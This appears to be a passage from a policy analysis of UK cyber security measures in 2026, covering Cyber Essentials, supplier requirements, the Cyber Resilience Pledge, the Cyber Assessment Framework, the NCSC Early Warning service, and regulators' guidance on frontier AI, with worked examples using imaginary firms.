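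A firm can also put the five controls in place without applying for a certificate, and many believe they have. In the 2023 breaches survey, 20% of all businesses, and 61% of large ones, reported having controls in all five areas. Some of those businesses were probably wrong. Pye Tait questioned 53 organisations that had no Cyber Essentials certificate but had ISO 27001, a demanding international standard for managing information security, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

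In The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI thought the results among certified organisations were promising, but that so few were certified that it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money. Jarnecki also complained that the government had offered plenty of incentives and no penalties, but doubted that making the certificate compulsory would be worth the cost of enforcement.

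### Price and the November discount

On 3 November 2026 the government cut the price of Cyber Essentials by 75% for micro, small and medium-sized businesses. They now pay £80 to £125 plus VAT, depending on size, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), so the full price must be £320 to £500 a year.

That fee can fairly be called inexpensive for most firms with employees, but it covers only the assessment. The imaginary letting agency also had to pay for a more expensive accounts package and might have had to replace two computers. Most users in an earlier DSIT study found the scheme affordable and easy to attain, but that finding leaves out firms that had given up or never tried.

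LBC's *‘Vulnerable’ SMEs to get discount on Government-backed cyber security scheme* reports that a business qualifies for the discount only if it has not held a certificate in the past four years, and that applications are first come, first served until the money runs out. The First Step Fund, which pays for the discount, has £2.4 million and closes at the end of March 2027, according to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026). A separate grant pays the whole fee for some suppliers of companies that have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge.

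The most certificates the fund could subsidise is 10,000, if every applicant paid the lowest price:

£2,400,000 ÷ (£320 − £80) = 10,000

If every applicant paid the highest price, each subsidy would be £375 and the fund would cover 6,400 certificates. The government expects it to cover about 6,000, which works out at £400 each, so it has probably allowed for VAT or running costs. Even 10,000 certificates would reach only 0.7% of the businesses that have employees and are small enough to qualify.

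Many of those firms would have certified anyway. In the first half of 2026 the scheme issued about 1,080 new certificates a month, most of them to businesses below the size limit. At that rate, around 5,400 organisations would get their first certificate during the five months of the offer even without the discount. They could use up most of the fund, in which case the government would have paid for very little extra security.

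Price may not be the main obstacle to adoption, because a discount can't attract businesses that haven't heard of Cyber Essentials. Only 12% of businesses in the latest breaches survey had heard of it, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026).

The government could use the fund to measure how well the certificate works. If the money runs out early, some firms will apply just in time and others just too late. The two groups should be about equally careful, so comparing their incidents a year later would avoid most of the selection problem in the insurance figure. With only a few thousand firms and few serious attacks, the comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

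### Growth since the letter

The scheme issued 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, 2,340 more than in the year to March. Each total covers twelve months, so the increase means that the scheme issued 2,340 more certificates in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025. These figures don't show that the letter caused the increase, because the scheme had been growing at a similar pace for some time.

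New certificates are the best place to look for an effect, because nearly three-quarters of basic certificates go to organisations renewing an old one. CyberSmart's tables allow a comparison with the year before:

| Quarter | New basic certificates | Same quarter a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 3,037 | 2,172 | 40% |
| October–December 2025 | 2,907 | 2,446 | 19% |
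| January–March 2026 | 3,271 | 2,507 | 30% |
| April–June 2026 | 3,187 | 2,470 | 29% |

New certificates grew no faster in the quarter when the letter was sent than in the quarter before. The letter may have had an effect after the period these figures cover, since a firm that read it in April and had to replace computers first might not have certified until the autumn.

Later figures alone won't show whether the April request increased uptake, because other events around that time may also have affected it. The attack on JLR was in the news from September 2025, ministers wrote to large and small companies that autumn, and in February 2026 DSIT began advertising the scheme on radio, podcasts and social media. Some firms probably rushed to open an application before stricter rules took effect on 27 April. The pledge followed in July and the discount in November.

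There is no sign of a surge in renewals either. CyberSmart estimates that about 85% of the certificates due to expire in April to June were renewed, the lowest rate in two years of data. The stricter rules could have put some holders off, though one low quarter is weak evidence of that.

Applicants also state why they want the certificate. In the year to June, 40% wanted to give their customers confidence, 30% wanted to improve their security in general, 12% needed it for a commercial contract and 11% for a government one. The form's options almost certainly explain why Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026) reported that no organisation had certified because a customer asked. The answer "required by a customer" dropped to zero in 2024, which CyberSmart attributes to a change in the options, and a firm whose customer insists on the certificate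 can still choose "commercial contract". None of the listed reasons would show that a firm applied because of the ministers' letter.

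## Security demands on suppliers and the framework for large organisations

As part of their second step, Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to build Cyber Essentials into their supply chains. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook* explains how. In the NCSC's experience, customers that want much better security from their suppliers have to require the certificate, and recommending it to a few suppliers achieves little.

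### A grocer with 300 suppliers

A regional grocery chain with 300 suppliers, for example, would first have to list them. This is harder than it sounds, because the accounts department knows whom the chain pays and the IT department knows who has a login, but probably nobody has ever compared the two lists.

The grocer then asks what an attacker could reach through each supplier and how long the shops could manage without it. The NCSC also suggests considering reputation, legal consequences and people's safety. It advises customers to sort suppliers into a few groups with different requirements, so that the demands are realistic. The figures in this table are invented.

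| Kind of supplier | Number | Already have a certificate | What the grocer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can log in to important systems or holds a lot of personal data (IT support, payroll, remote monitoring of fridges) | 12 | 8, of which 5 have Plus | Cyber Essentials Plus |
| Has a limited login or a little personal data (delivery firms, a marketing agency) | 48 | 15 | Cyber Essentials |
| Has no access but would be hard to replace (the only local dairy) | 20 | 4 | Cyber Essentials and a plan for making deliveries during an attack |
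| Has no access and is easy to replace (window cleaners, a florist) | 220 | 9 | Nothing, but the grocer recommends the certificate |

The third column takes only minutes to fill in with IASME's free Supplier Check Tool, which accepts up to 5,000 names at a time. The tool shows which companies have a certificate, the certificate's level and the parts of the organisation it covers.

The grocer requires a certificate from 80 suppliers, 53 of which don't have one. If it required one from all 300, 264 would have to apply. At the full price of £320 to £500 for small and medium-sized firms, the yearly fees would be roughly £17,000 to £26,500 for the 53, compared with £84,500 to £132,000 for the 264, before VAT and any Plus audits. Certifying the florist would make the florist safer but do very little for the grocer, whose main risk from the florist is a fake invoice. Calling a known number before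 changing any bank details is a better defence against that.

### Contracts and checks

Customers can most easily add the requirement when they sign or renew a contract, because a supplier can refuse a change partway through. The clause should state the level of certificate, the parts of the supplier's business it must cover and the date by which the supplier needs it. The NCSC also advises customers to consider a right to audit, a penalty for letting the certificate lapse, and whether the supplier must pass the requirement on to its own subcontractors.

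Someone then has to keep checking that suppliers' certificates are still valid. If 80 suppliers each renew once a year, a certificate expires every four or five days on average. A grocer that checks only in January could miss a lapse for almost a year, while checking every quarter would find it within about three months.

The certificate's scope matters as much as its date. More than 90% of organisations certify everything, according to the NCSC, but it is up to the customer to check. A genuine certificate could cover the IT support company's head office but not the separate support centre whose staff log in to the grocer's tills, so the grocer would have no assurance about the people who could do it the most harm.

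A certificate with the right scope is a minimum, and officials accept in the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026) that for many suppliers it will not give enough assurance on its own. For example, the scheme does not cover the payroll company's custom-built website, so the grocer should ask separately who tests it.

### Suppliers that cannot comply

Some suppliers will miss the deadline for good reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

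A two-person firm that designs labels may not know how to fix the problems the questionnaire reveals. It can get a free half-hour with a Cyber Advisor, an NCSC-approved consultant. The grocer can buy it more time at £120 an hour, or give it a voucher towards the fee. Five hours of advice would cost £600, which may be less than the cost of finding another designer.

The dairy's bottling line runs on a computer too old to receive updates. The dairy can still get certified, because Cyber Essentials focuses on ordinary IT rather than machines that control equipment. It should isolate the bottling line, and any link between the line and the office network must meet the scheme's requirements.

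The NCSC recommends asking foreign suppliers for evidence of the same controls, because a fruit grower in Spain, for example, can't easily use a British scheme. A large software company may offer ISO 27001 certification instead. A grocer buying from either can accept other proof but should ask about each of the five controls, since companies certified to ISO 27001 don't always meet them all.

If a supplier refuses, the grocer can replace it or limit its access, for instance by enabling the fridge contractor's login only during a repair. If neither is possible, the directors should decide openly whether to accept the risk, and for how long.

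The cost of these demands falls mainly on small suppliers. One certificate can satisfy a dozen customers and spare the supplier their questionnaires, so it is good value for a firm with many customers. But a craft baker who earns £600 a year from the grocer, and would have to pay £320 for the assessment and £500 for a new laptop, would do better to drop the contract.

### The evidence from St James's Place

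The best-known evidence that such requirements work comes from St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents there fell by about 80%, which Matthew Smith, the company's head of cyber security, dated from 2023 and attributed to the controls. The company has more than 2,800 partner firms, ranging from one or two people to over 300, and Smith told IASME that more than 1,600 of them went through certification within six months.

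That is a large effect in a large network, and the certificates probably contributed to it. But Smith gave no number of incidents and had no comparison group. The company also held regional events, webinars and training sessions to persuade its partners, and staff who have just heard how a colleague lost money to a fraudster may be more careful whether or not their firm is certified. If some partners certified months after the others, the company could compare the two groups over those months, though the keenest firms probably certified first.

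The case is also unusual because the partners trade under the St James's Place name, so they could hardly ignore its demands, whereas a dairy with many customers could ignore a grocer's. The partners had to pass the audit for Cyber Essentials Plus, too. Smith said this gave far more assurance than the basic certificate, but admitted that it was "no small cost".

The government leaves out most of these details. Its information pack calls Cyber Essentials "proven to be effective" and says that "some organisations" which required it saw up to 80% fewer incidents. The link leads to this one company, and the pack doesn't mention that the figure is for Cyber Essentials Plus. In 2024 Clark also said that organisations which require the certificate have fewer incidents through third parties, but gave no figure. Few users in DSIT's evaluation had noticed such a drop in incidents, though most found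 it too hard to judge.

Only 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% look further down the chain, according to *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, the accountancy body ICAEW's summary of the latest breaches survey. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that 48% of large businesses review their immediate suppliers. A year earlier, the UK government's figures were 45% for large businesses, 32% for medium ones and 11% for micro ones. A micro business with three suppliers may reasonably skip a formal review, but large companies have less excuse, and about half of them don't do one.

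### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

On 22 April 2026, a week after the letter, the government published the text of a voluntary pledge. According to the government, Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, had already written to the heads of more than 180 leading companies to encourage them to sign. The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) refers to the October 2025 letter to large companies, not the April one, and its three actions match the three requests in the October letter. The declaration is more precise than either letter, but in one respect less demanding than the April letter.

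| Subject | April letter | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Discuss cyber risk regularly and use the governance code | Carry out every action in the code; all directors take NCSC training within three months and then every year |
| Early Warning | Join | Join within one month |
| The company's own certificate | Obtain Cyber Essentials | Not required |
| Suppliers | Build Cyber Essentials into supply chains | Register for the Supplier Check Tool within two months, audit the whole supply chain and decide by risk which suppliers need a certificate |
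| Publicity | None | Publish the signed pledge within two months and a progress report every year |

A signatory can therefore demand a certificate from its suppliers without holding one itself. The government says this action is meant to raise standards across supply chains, and it still encourages signatories to get certified. A small supplier might find this hard to accept. The NCSC suggests that customers without a certificate tell their suppliers they are working towards one.

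The demand on suppliers is also flexible, because boards can grant exemptions. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that signatories would "demand that your suppliers are Cyber Essentials certified", and Infosecurity Magazine reported that they must do so throughout their supply chains. The board may exempt suppliers if the decision fits the company's attitude to risk and it gets adequate assurance in some other way. The grocer, which exempts 220 of its 300 suppliers, could therefore sign. A company that exempted nearly all its suppliers could also sign if its board too readily accepted other assurance as adequate.

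### Who signed, and what happens if they break the pledge

Kendall launched the pledge at 10 Downing Street in July. DSIT's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge* reported more than 60 signatories, including Marks & Spencer, Nationwide and Microsoft UK. The number had passed 140 by mid-September and 230 by early November, according to DCMS.

The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* found 70 names on the launch list. Fewer than 15 belonged to the FTSE 350, although ministers had written to every company in that index eight months earlier. Another 20 were major suppliers to the government, which had invited them to sign through a separate charter. DSIT did not answer when The Record asked whether signing affected these suppliers' chances of winning public contracts. Some of the rest were small security consultancies, for which signing works much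 like advertising.

SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) noted that the outsourcing company Capita signed despite serious data breaches and a large fine, while JLR, Co-op and Harrods were absent. The pledge is about what a company will do next, so Capita's past breaches matter less. The absence of big names is a better reason to doubt the pledge, since one large retailer can put pressure on hundreds of suppliers.

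Officials can check whether a signatory has joined Early Warning, registered for the Supplier Check Tool and put the declaration on its website. They have no formal way of checking whether the board has carried out all 22 actions in the governance code or discussed an honest audit of suppliers. The only sanction for failing to complete an action is that the company may have to leave the pledge. Signatories' first progress reports aren't due until 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will keep their promises.

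Jamie MacColl of RUSI thought the number of signatories was low. MacColl told The Record that most FTSE 350 companies probably meet an equivalent standard already and have little reason to get Cyber Essentials certification when they hold certificates with many more controls. That is a fair objection to the April letter, but it doesn't explain why companies would avoid a pledge that doesn't require them to be certified themselves. The work of auditing thousands of suppliers and reporting on it publicly seems more likely to have deterred them.

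MacColl also described a pattern in British cyber policy, in which the government consults, issues a code, tries a voluntary pledge and then regulates. On this view, a poor response to the pledge would give ministers grounds for a law, though trying the pledge first could delay that law by several years.

The government defends its voluntary approach partly by arguing, as Jarvis put it, that government has no substitute for companies' own decisions, and partly by promising signatories public recognition and an advantage over competitors. Kendall called the steps "practical, achievable and proven to make a difference", but the evidence for the supplier step is mostly the St James's Place figure. Ministers may revise the actions after a year. They have not explained what they would do about a large company that never signs.

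Since November, signatories have been able to nominate small and medium-sized suppliers for free certification, which gives companies a more tangible reason to join. Some of these suppliers also get a Cyber Advisor. A £7 million grant funds this until March 2029, according to techUK. If the fee and the advice together cost £1,000 per supplier, the grant would cover 7,000 suppliers, or about 30 for each of the 230 signatories. That would help the grocer, which needs 53 of its suppliers to certify.

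### The Cyber Assessment Framework

Kendall and Jarvis recommended that large organisations use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which is much more demanding than Cyber Essentials. The NCSC wrote it for organisations that provide essential services, such as electricity or water, and the security requirements under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are meant to be consistent with it. The NCSC released the current version, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, on 6 August 2025, according to NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4*. The framework has four objectives, divided into 14 principles.

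| Objective | Principles |
|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain |
| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Policies and procedures; identity and access control; data security; system security; resilient networks and systems; staff awareness and training |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring; threat hunting |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned |

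Cyber Essentials mainly covers part of objective B. It has no equivalent to objective C, under which an organisation looks for intruders who have got past its defences, and it does not cover recovery.

Each principle has one or more "contributing outcomes", 41 in all. The three for governance, for example, are direction from the board, clear roles, and sound decisions about risk. For each outcome the NCSC lists indicators, short statements that an assessor compares with what the organisation does. If any of the "not achieved" statements is true, the outcome normally gets that grade, the lowest. To get "achieved", all the statements listed for that grade should normally be true. Many outcomes also have a middle grade, "partially achieved", with its own list.

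The assessor, who may be internal or external, has to use judgement. An organisation can miss an indicator and still achieve the outcome if another measure serves the same purpose. The NCSC warns against using the lists as a checklist, because it wants to know whether the security works. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, has fixed rules that a firm either passes or fails.

A CAF assessment produces 41 grades and no overall pass mark. A regulator or other supervising body can set a target, called a profile, which lists the grades needed for some or all of the outcomes. The NCSC doesn't set these targets. The UK government's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) shows what an outside review looks like. In it, reviewers compare one system at a fictional "Ministry of Ministries" with the government's baseline profile. The 55-page sample includes a table of risks and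 recommendations. It gives managers far more useful detail than a certificate does, but a customer would struggle to use such reports to compare two suppliers.

A large private company that follows the ministers' advice may have no regulator to set its profile, so its directors must choose their own target and could choose an easy one. They would do well to use a profile from a similar regulated industry or ask an outside assessor to suggest one.

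### Grading the grocer's suppliers

The outcome on supply chains, A4.a, shows how the grading works. The table gives the main indicators in shortened form.

| Subject | Not achieved if | Partially achieved if | Achieved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | The organisation has little or no view of them | It knows who they are | It also considers suppliers' ownership, nationality and subcontracting when it buys |
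| Suppliers' security | Relevant contracts don't set suitable security duties | Suppliers can show suitable protection against common threats | Critical suppliers can show suitable protection against capable, well-resourced attackers |
| Access | Suppliers' access is unrestricted, unmonitored or bypasses the organisation's own controls | It knows every outside connection and has assurance that each meets its requirements | It manages every connection effectively and in proportion to the risk |
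| Incidents | (no indicator) | Its plans cover incidents at suppliers | It and its suppliers help each other to resolve incidents where appropriate |

Suppose all 80 of the grocer's important suppliers now have their certificates. The grocer decides that its essential function is keeping the shops stocked with food, and an assessor looks at the suppliers whose systems support that function. The company that monitors the fridges passes its night work to a subcontractor the grocer has never heard of. The subcontractor's staff use a permanent login that nobody monitors. Two of the "not achieved" statements are therefore true, so the grocer gets the lowest grade despite its 80 certificates.

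The grocer finds out who the subcontractor is, adds it to the contract, restricts the login to the fridge system and records every use. It also includes an attack on the fridge company in its next rehearsal. If the other statements in the middle column are also true, the grade rises to "partially achieved". The certificates help because they are reasonable evidence of protection against common threats.

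To reach the top grade, the grocer would need its critical suppliers to show they could withstand a skilled, well-funded attacker. Cyber Essentials was never meant to test that, so it can't get the grocer to the top grade. The fridge company might need to hire specialists to attack its systems, then fix any weaknesses they found. Whether this is worth the expense depends on how much food the grocer would lose if someone turned the fridges off, and on how soon AI gives ordinary criminals the abilities of well-resourced ones. The top grade for risk management also requires organisations to anticipate technology that attackers could use against them.

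The framework takes time to apply and keep up to date. English councils already working with the previous version were due to move to 4.0 in late 2026 or 2027, according to Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*. A company that asks a council for its results may therefore get grades based on either version.

Companies like the grocer need more than the five controls in Cyber Essentials but find the CAF's 41 outcomes daunting. In its November 2026 review, the NCSC said it was making the CAF easier to use and developing a single path from the Cyber Action Toolkit through Cyber Essentials to the CAF, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Until that path exists, the grocer could start with the outcomes that address its worst risks, such as those on suppliers' access and recovery, and leave the rest for later years.

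## NCSC advice, regulators' letters and the Early Warning service

As their third step, Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to follow the NCSC's advice and join its Early Warning service. They told regulated sectors to expect advice from their regulators as well. They said Early Warning gives organisations "invaluable time to act before an incident escalates". That time depends on what the NCSC can see from outside the organisation and how soon someone reads its email alert.

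### From registration to alert

Any UK organisation with a domain name or a static IP address can join Early Warning for free. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and it is static if the internet provider never changes it. The imaginary letting agency has a domain for its website and email, and a static address at the office so that staff can connect from home.

The office manager creates an account on MyNCSC, the NCSC's online portal. Lineal's *NCSC Early Warning* (2025), a guide from an IT provider, advises protecting the account with MFA and adding colleagues who should also see the alerts. If nobody from the agency has joined MyNCSC before, NCSC staff review the request. The manager then enters the agency's domain and IP address. The NCSC does not ask members to prove that these are theirs, which saves time but means a mistyped digit may go unnoticed. An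 agency that registered the wrong address would receive no alerts about its own network and could assume that the network had no problems.

For this service, the NCSC collects reports, which it calls events, from its own work and from public, commercial and closed sources, including some it describes as unavailable elsewhere. It does not scan members' networks for them. Each event links an IP address or domain to something suspicious. For example, a company that scans the whole internet may have found an exposed database there, or researchers may have taken over a server that criminals used to control infected computers and recorded every address that still contacts it.

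The NCSC then picks out the events that match its members' addresses and domains, and emails them to members in batches. In 2022 it received 1.49 billion events and passed on 32.8 million of them, about 2.2%, to 5,910 organisations, according to its *Active Cyber Defence* report for that year. When the service launched in 2021, it reported threats daily and weaknesses weekly, according to *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*, so a member could wait up to a week to hear about a weakness the NCSC already knew about.

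### What each alert means

The NCSC described three kinds of alert in its report on 2022, and that year it also began warning members about stolen passwords. The last column of the table gives the usual practice for responding to incidents, not NCSC instructions.

| Alert | What it means | Example | What to do on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | An attacker has probably got into the network already | A computer has malware on it | Find the computer, disconnect it and start the incident plan |
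| Potentially malicious activity | Someone may be using the member's equipment to attack others | A computer in the office is scanning the internet | Ask whether a colleague did it on purpose, and if not, treat it as a break-in |
| Vulnerability or open port | Anyone on the internet can reach a weak or unnecessary service, but there is no sign yet that an attacker has used it | A database is open to the internet | Close or restrict the service, install updates and check the logs for strangers |
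| Stolen credentials | Criminals have an employee's password | The employee typed it into a phishing site | Change the password, end all open sessions and turn on MFA |

The most urgent alerts concern malware that criminals often install shortly before ransomware. In 2022 the NCSC sent these alerts to 56 organisations. It also found Conficker, malware from 2008, on 2,869 addresses. A Conficker alert is less urgent but still worth following up, because it suggests that somebody has neglected a computer for years.

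### One alert from email to repair

Suppose a negotiator at the letting agency opens an attachment on an office laptop at 14:10 on a Monday. The attachment installs the kind of malware that precedes ransomware, and the malware contacts the attackers' server. One of the NCSC's sources records the contact. At 09:00 on Tuesday the office manager receives an email with the agency's IP address, the time of the contact and the name of the malware.

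The manager first has to decide whether the email is genuine, since a criminal could easily fake one. The NCSC has a verification service for this and never asks for payment, according to its *Incident management* page.

The alert can't identify the laptop, because all the computers in the office share one public address. The IT contractor looks in the router's log for a device that contacted the server at 14:10 and finds the negotiator's laptop within half an hour. Without a log, the contractor would have to check all twelve computers.

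The contractor disconnects the laptop but leaves it switched on, because some evidence exists only in its memory. The contractor uses another computer to change the negotiator's passwords, end all open sessions and look for rules that secretly forward email. The manager calls the insurer. At noon the contractor finds that someone used the laptop on Monday evening to open a folder of tenants' passports. The agency now has until noon on Friday to report the breach to the ICO.

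On Wednesday the contractor wipes the laptop, reinstalls its software and checks the other computers. The manager watches for new alerts over the following weeks, but a lack of alerts won't prove the attackers have gone, because they may have left a second program that contacts a server that doesn't appear in any of the NCSC's sources.

The agency lost some data but kept its systems because the attackers were slow. If they had started encrypting files on Monday night, the email would have come too late. It would also have been little use if the manager had been on holiday and nobody else had received the alerts.

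### What the service misses

Early Warning depends entirely on what the NCSC's sources can observe. In the original attack on the agency, the criminal wrote to tenants from the office manager's real email account. An outside observer would probably have seen nothing wrong with those emails, though the NCSC might have learned earlier that criminals had the account's password.

Home working creates another gap in Early Warning's coverage. If the negotiator had opened the attachment at home, the malware would have contacted its server from the negotiator's home IP address. The agency hasn't registered that address, and broadband providers often change their customers' IP addresses.

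A six-person accountancy firm with no office, whose staff work from home on laptops and keep everything in Microsoft 365, could join with its domain even though it has no static IP address. It would probably benefit most from alerts about stolen passwords, which the Department for Education's *Early warning service* page lists among the service's warnings. The firm is unlikely to be alerted to an infected laptop or an unsafe Microsoft 365 setting, because the first would involve an employee's home IP address and the second would involve Microsoft's. Joining is still worth the few minutes it takes, but the firm would learn more from the sign-in records in its Microsoft account.

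Early Warning also does not block attacks. The NCSC has a separate service, Protective DNS, that stops devices from reaching known harmful sites and malware from contacting its controllers. According to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services* page, only the public sector and some social housing providers can use it. Private firms get some of the same protection indirectly, because the NCSC shares lists of harmful sites with internet and IT providers, which block them for their customers.

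The NCSC sometimes contacts victims that have never joined Early Warning, and it has begun a pilot called Proactive Notifications. CyberMaterial reports that the pilot focuses on UK domains and networks and will not cover every system or vulnerability. The NCSC advises organisations to join Early Warning as well.

The NCSC says it does not share an organisation's details with regulators such as the ICO without consent, though it may share some with the police. This may matter to directors who worry that joining Early Warning will bring their problems to a regulator's attention.

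### Members and the evidence of an effect

The NCSC's 2026 annual review covers September 2025 to August 2026. According to techUK's summary of the review, enrolment in Early Warning rose by 52%, and the NCSC matched more than 50 million events to members in twelve months. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* adds that the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises.

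The previous review counted 13,178 members, according to HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*. If membership grew by 52%, the total is now about 20,000. But the 52% could instead refer to a rise in annual sign-ups. The NCSC used a percentage that way in its report on 2022, when new sign-ups rose by 38% and total membership by about 60%.

Even 20,000 members is a small number. More than twice as many basic Cyber Essentials certificates are in force, although the certificate costs money and Early Warning is free. If every member were a business, they would make up only 1.4% of businesses with employees, and the real share is probably lower because schools, councils and charities can also join.

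The 50 million events are less alarming than they sound, because one infected computer can generate an event every day. The average of 2,500 for each of the 20,000 members is also a poor guide to a typical member, since a university has far more computers than a letting agency. The 8,500 organisations, around two in five members, are a better measure of how often the service finds something serious, though some of those suspicions will have turned out to be false alarms.

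The best evidence that alerts work comes from 2022. The NCSC looked at Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, which organisations often leave open to the internet by accident. Members who received an alert left it open for 19.7 days on average, compared with 49.3 days at non-members' addresses. Malware also lasted about 70% as long on members' addresses as on non-members'.

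These comparisons have the same weakness as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials. Organisations that join are probably more careful than those that don't, and many of the other addresses may belong to households or to firms with no IT staff. The NCSC could get a better estimate by comparing how long the same organisations left faults open before and after joining. It already has the data to do this, because its sources report on addresses whether or not their owners are members.

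Nearly 20 days is also a long time to leave Remote Desktop exposed. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking in each day. The chance of a break-in is then 33% over 19.7 days and 63% over 49.3 days, so fixing the problem sooner roughly halves the risk. If AI helped attackers raise the daily chance to 10%, the two figures would be 87% and 99%. The members' faster response would then reduce the risk very little unless they also became much faster.

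### Advice on frontier AI

The NCSC's general advice repeats much of what Cyber Essentials requires. Its newer guidance is about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. TechUK's report on the ministers' letter linked to two NCSC posts, one on why defenders need to be ready for these models and one by Jonathan Ellison, the NCSC's director of national resilience.

Richard Horne wrote that AI's ability to find vulnerabilities could be beneficial in the long term if software suppliers used it too, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Until then, the suppliers' customers have many updates to install.

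On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported. For decades, software companies have put off fixing weaknesses so they could release products sooner. Whitehouse expected AI to expose many of these weaknesses in quick succession, and suppliers to respond with a surge of updates. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw an update fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

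The NCSC advises organisations to update internet-facing systems first, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*. SQ Magazine (2026) lists three further recommendations: turning on automatic updates, including on embedded devices such as cameras; where it is secure, using "hot patching", which fixes software without a restart; and installing updates by default instead of deciding on each one.

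Suppose the letting agency's contractor normally installs four urgent updates a month by hand, at 45 minutes each, or three hours in total. If the number rises to 20, the work takes 15 hours, which the agency may not be able to afford. If 16 of the 20 install automatically, the contractor again needs only three hours and can start with the device that home workers connect to.

A firm with Cyber Essentials should already have automatic updates wherever they exist, so it has relatively little more to do to follow the advice. The main drawback of automatic updates is that one can break a program the business needs. That is usually an acceptable risk for an office laptop, but a dairy would want to test an update before installing it on the computer that runs its bottling line.

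In June the NCSC's director of operations said organisations could not patch everything and recommended that they also expose fewer systems, deal with old technology and strengthen access controls, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. Whitehouse made a similar argument in a Risky Business podcast, *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*.

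This is probably the most valuable addition to the basics, because it also helps against flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The letting agency could move its files to cloud storage and get rid of the device for home workers. Attackers could then no longer use any flaw in that device, known or unknown. But the agency would depend more on its cloud logins, and it would get less from Early Warning because outsiders could observe less equipment at its own address.

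By November the NCSC was arguing that nobody could find and patch every flaw by hand as fast as machines discover them. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) explains that the NCSC wants technology that prevents whole classes of vulnerability. That is mostly a job for software makers, and a small business can contribute only by choosing more secure products, if it can identify them.

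Some of the guidance covers using AI for defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a post written with the NCSC on how AI could help defenders strengthen their systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond automatically. The NCSC has also published ten questions to ask before using a model to look for vulnerabilities. Both are mainly useful to organisations with security staff, because finding flaws helps only if somebody has time to fix them. A small firm is more likely to get these defences through its antivirus software or email provider.

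The NCSC's warnings have also become more urgent. In June it joined its counterparts in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in a statement to leaders titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It said that the timeline for AI to transform attack and defence was "not years, it is months".

### What regulators asked for

Six days after the ministers' letter, Natalie Black, who runs the infrastructure group at Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, which in Ofcom's area means parts of the internet's infrastructure. She told them in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) to assess and reduce the risks from frontier AI, take measures in line with the Cyber Assessment Framework, and follow the NCSC's advice. She said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress.

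Black's letter was a little more cautious about the threat than the ministers' letter, calling Mythos "incrementally" rather than "substantially" more capable than earlier models. But it is more demanding, because these operators already have legal security duties under the 2018 regulations. Kendall and Jarvis could only urge ordinary businesses to read the NCSC's guidance, whereas Ofcom can ask an operator what it did about the guidance and, if it did nothing, consider whether it has met its duties.

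The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury took a similar approach in a joint statement on 15 May. It was addressed to all regulated firms and to financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems (Cooley, *Busy Week for AI*, 2026). The authorities want firms to be able to protect themselves against attacks, and to detect, contain and respond to them (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). Firms should also recover quickly and keep up with the NCSC's publications (FCA, 2026).

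*Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (RegTech Analyst, 2026) reports that the authorities encouraged firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work as fast as AI-driven attacks. This goes well beyond Cyber Essentials. A large bank can build or buy such defences and employ people to supervise them, but a five-person mortgage broker could reasonably consider the idea and conclude that the automatic protection in its existing software is enough.

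The authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless describes the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. That reading is sensible, because firms may need stronger controls to meet the same requirement for adequate controls as attacks improve. The statement would also make it harder for a firm to argue after an attack that it could not have known about the risk.

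No regulator will write to the letting agency about frontier AI, but data protection law still requires it to keep its tenants' documents secure, and the ICO can fine it if it fails. The NCSC says regulators such as the ICO may take into account whether a victim contacted the NCSC promptly, which gives the agency a reason to act on an alert the day it arrives.

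## Whether ordinary security measures are enough against AI-enabled attacks

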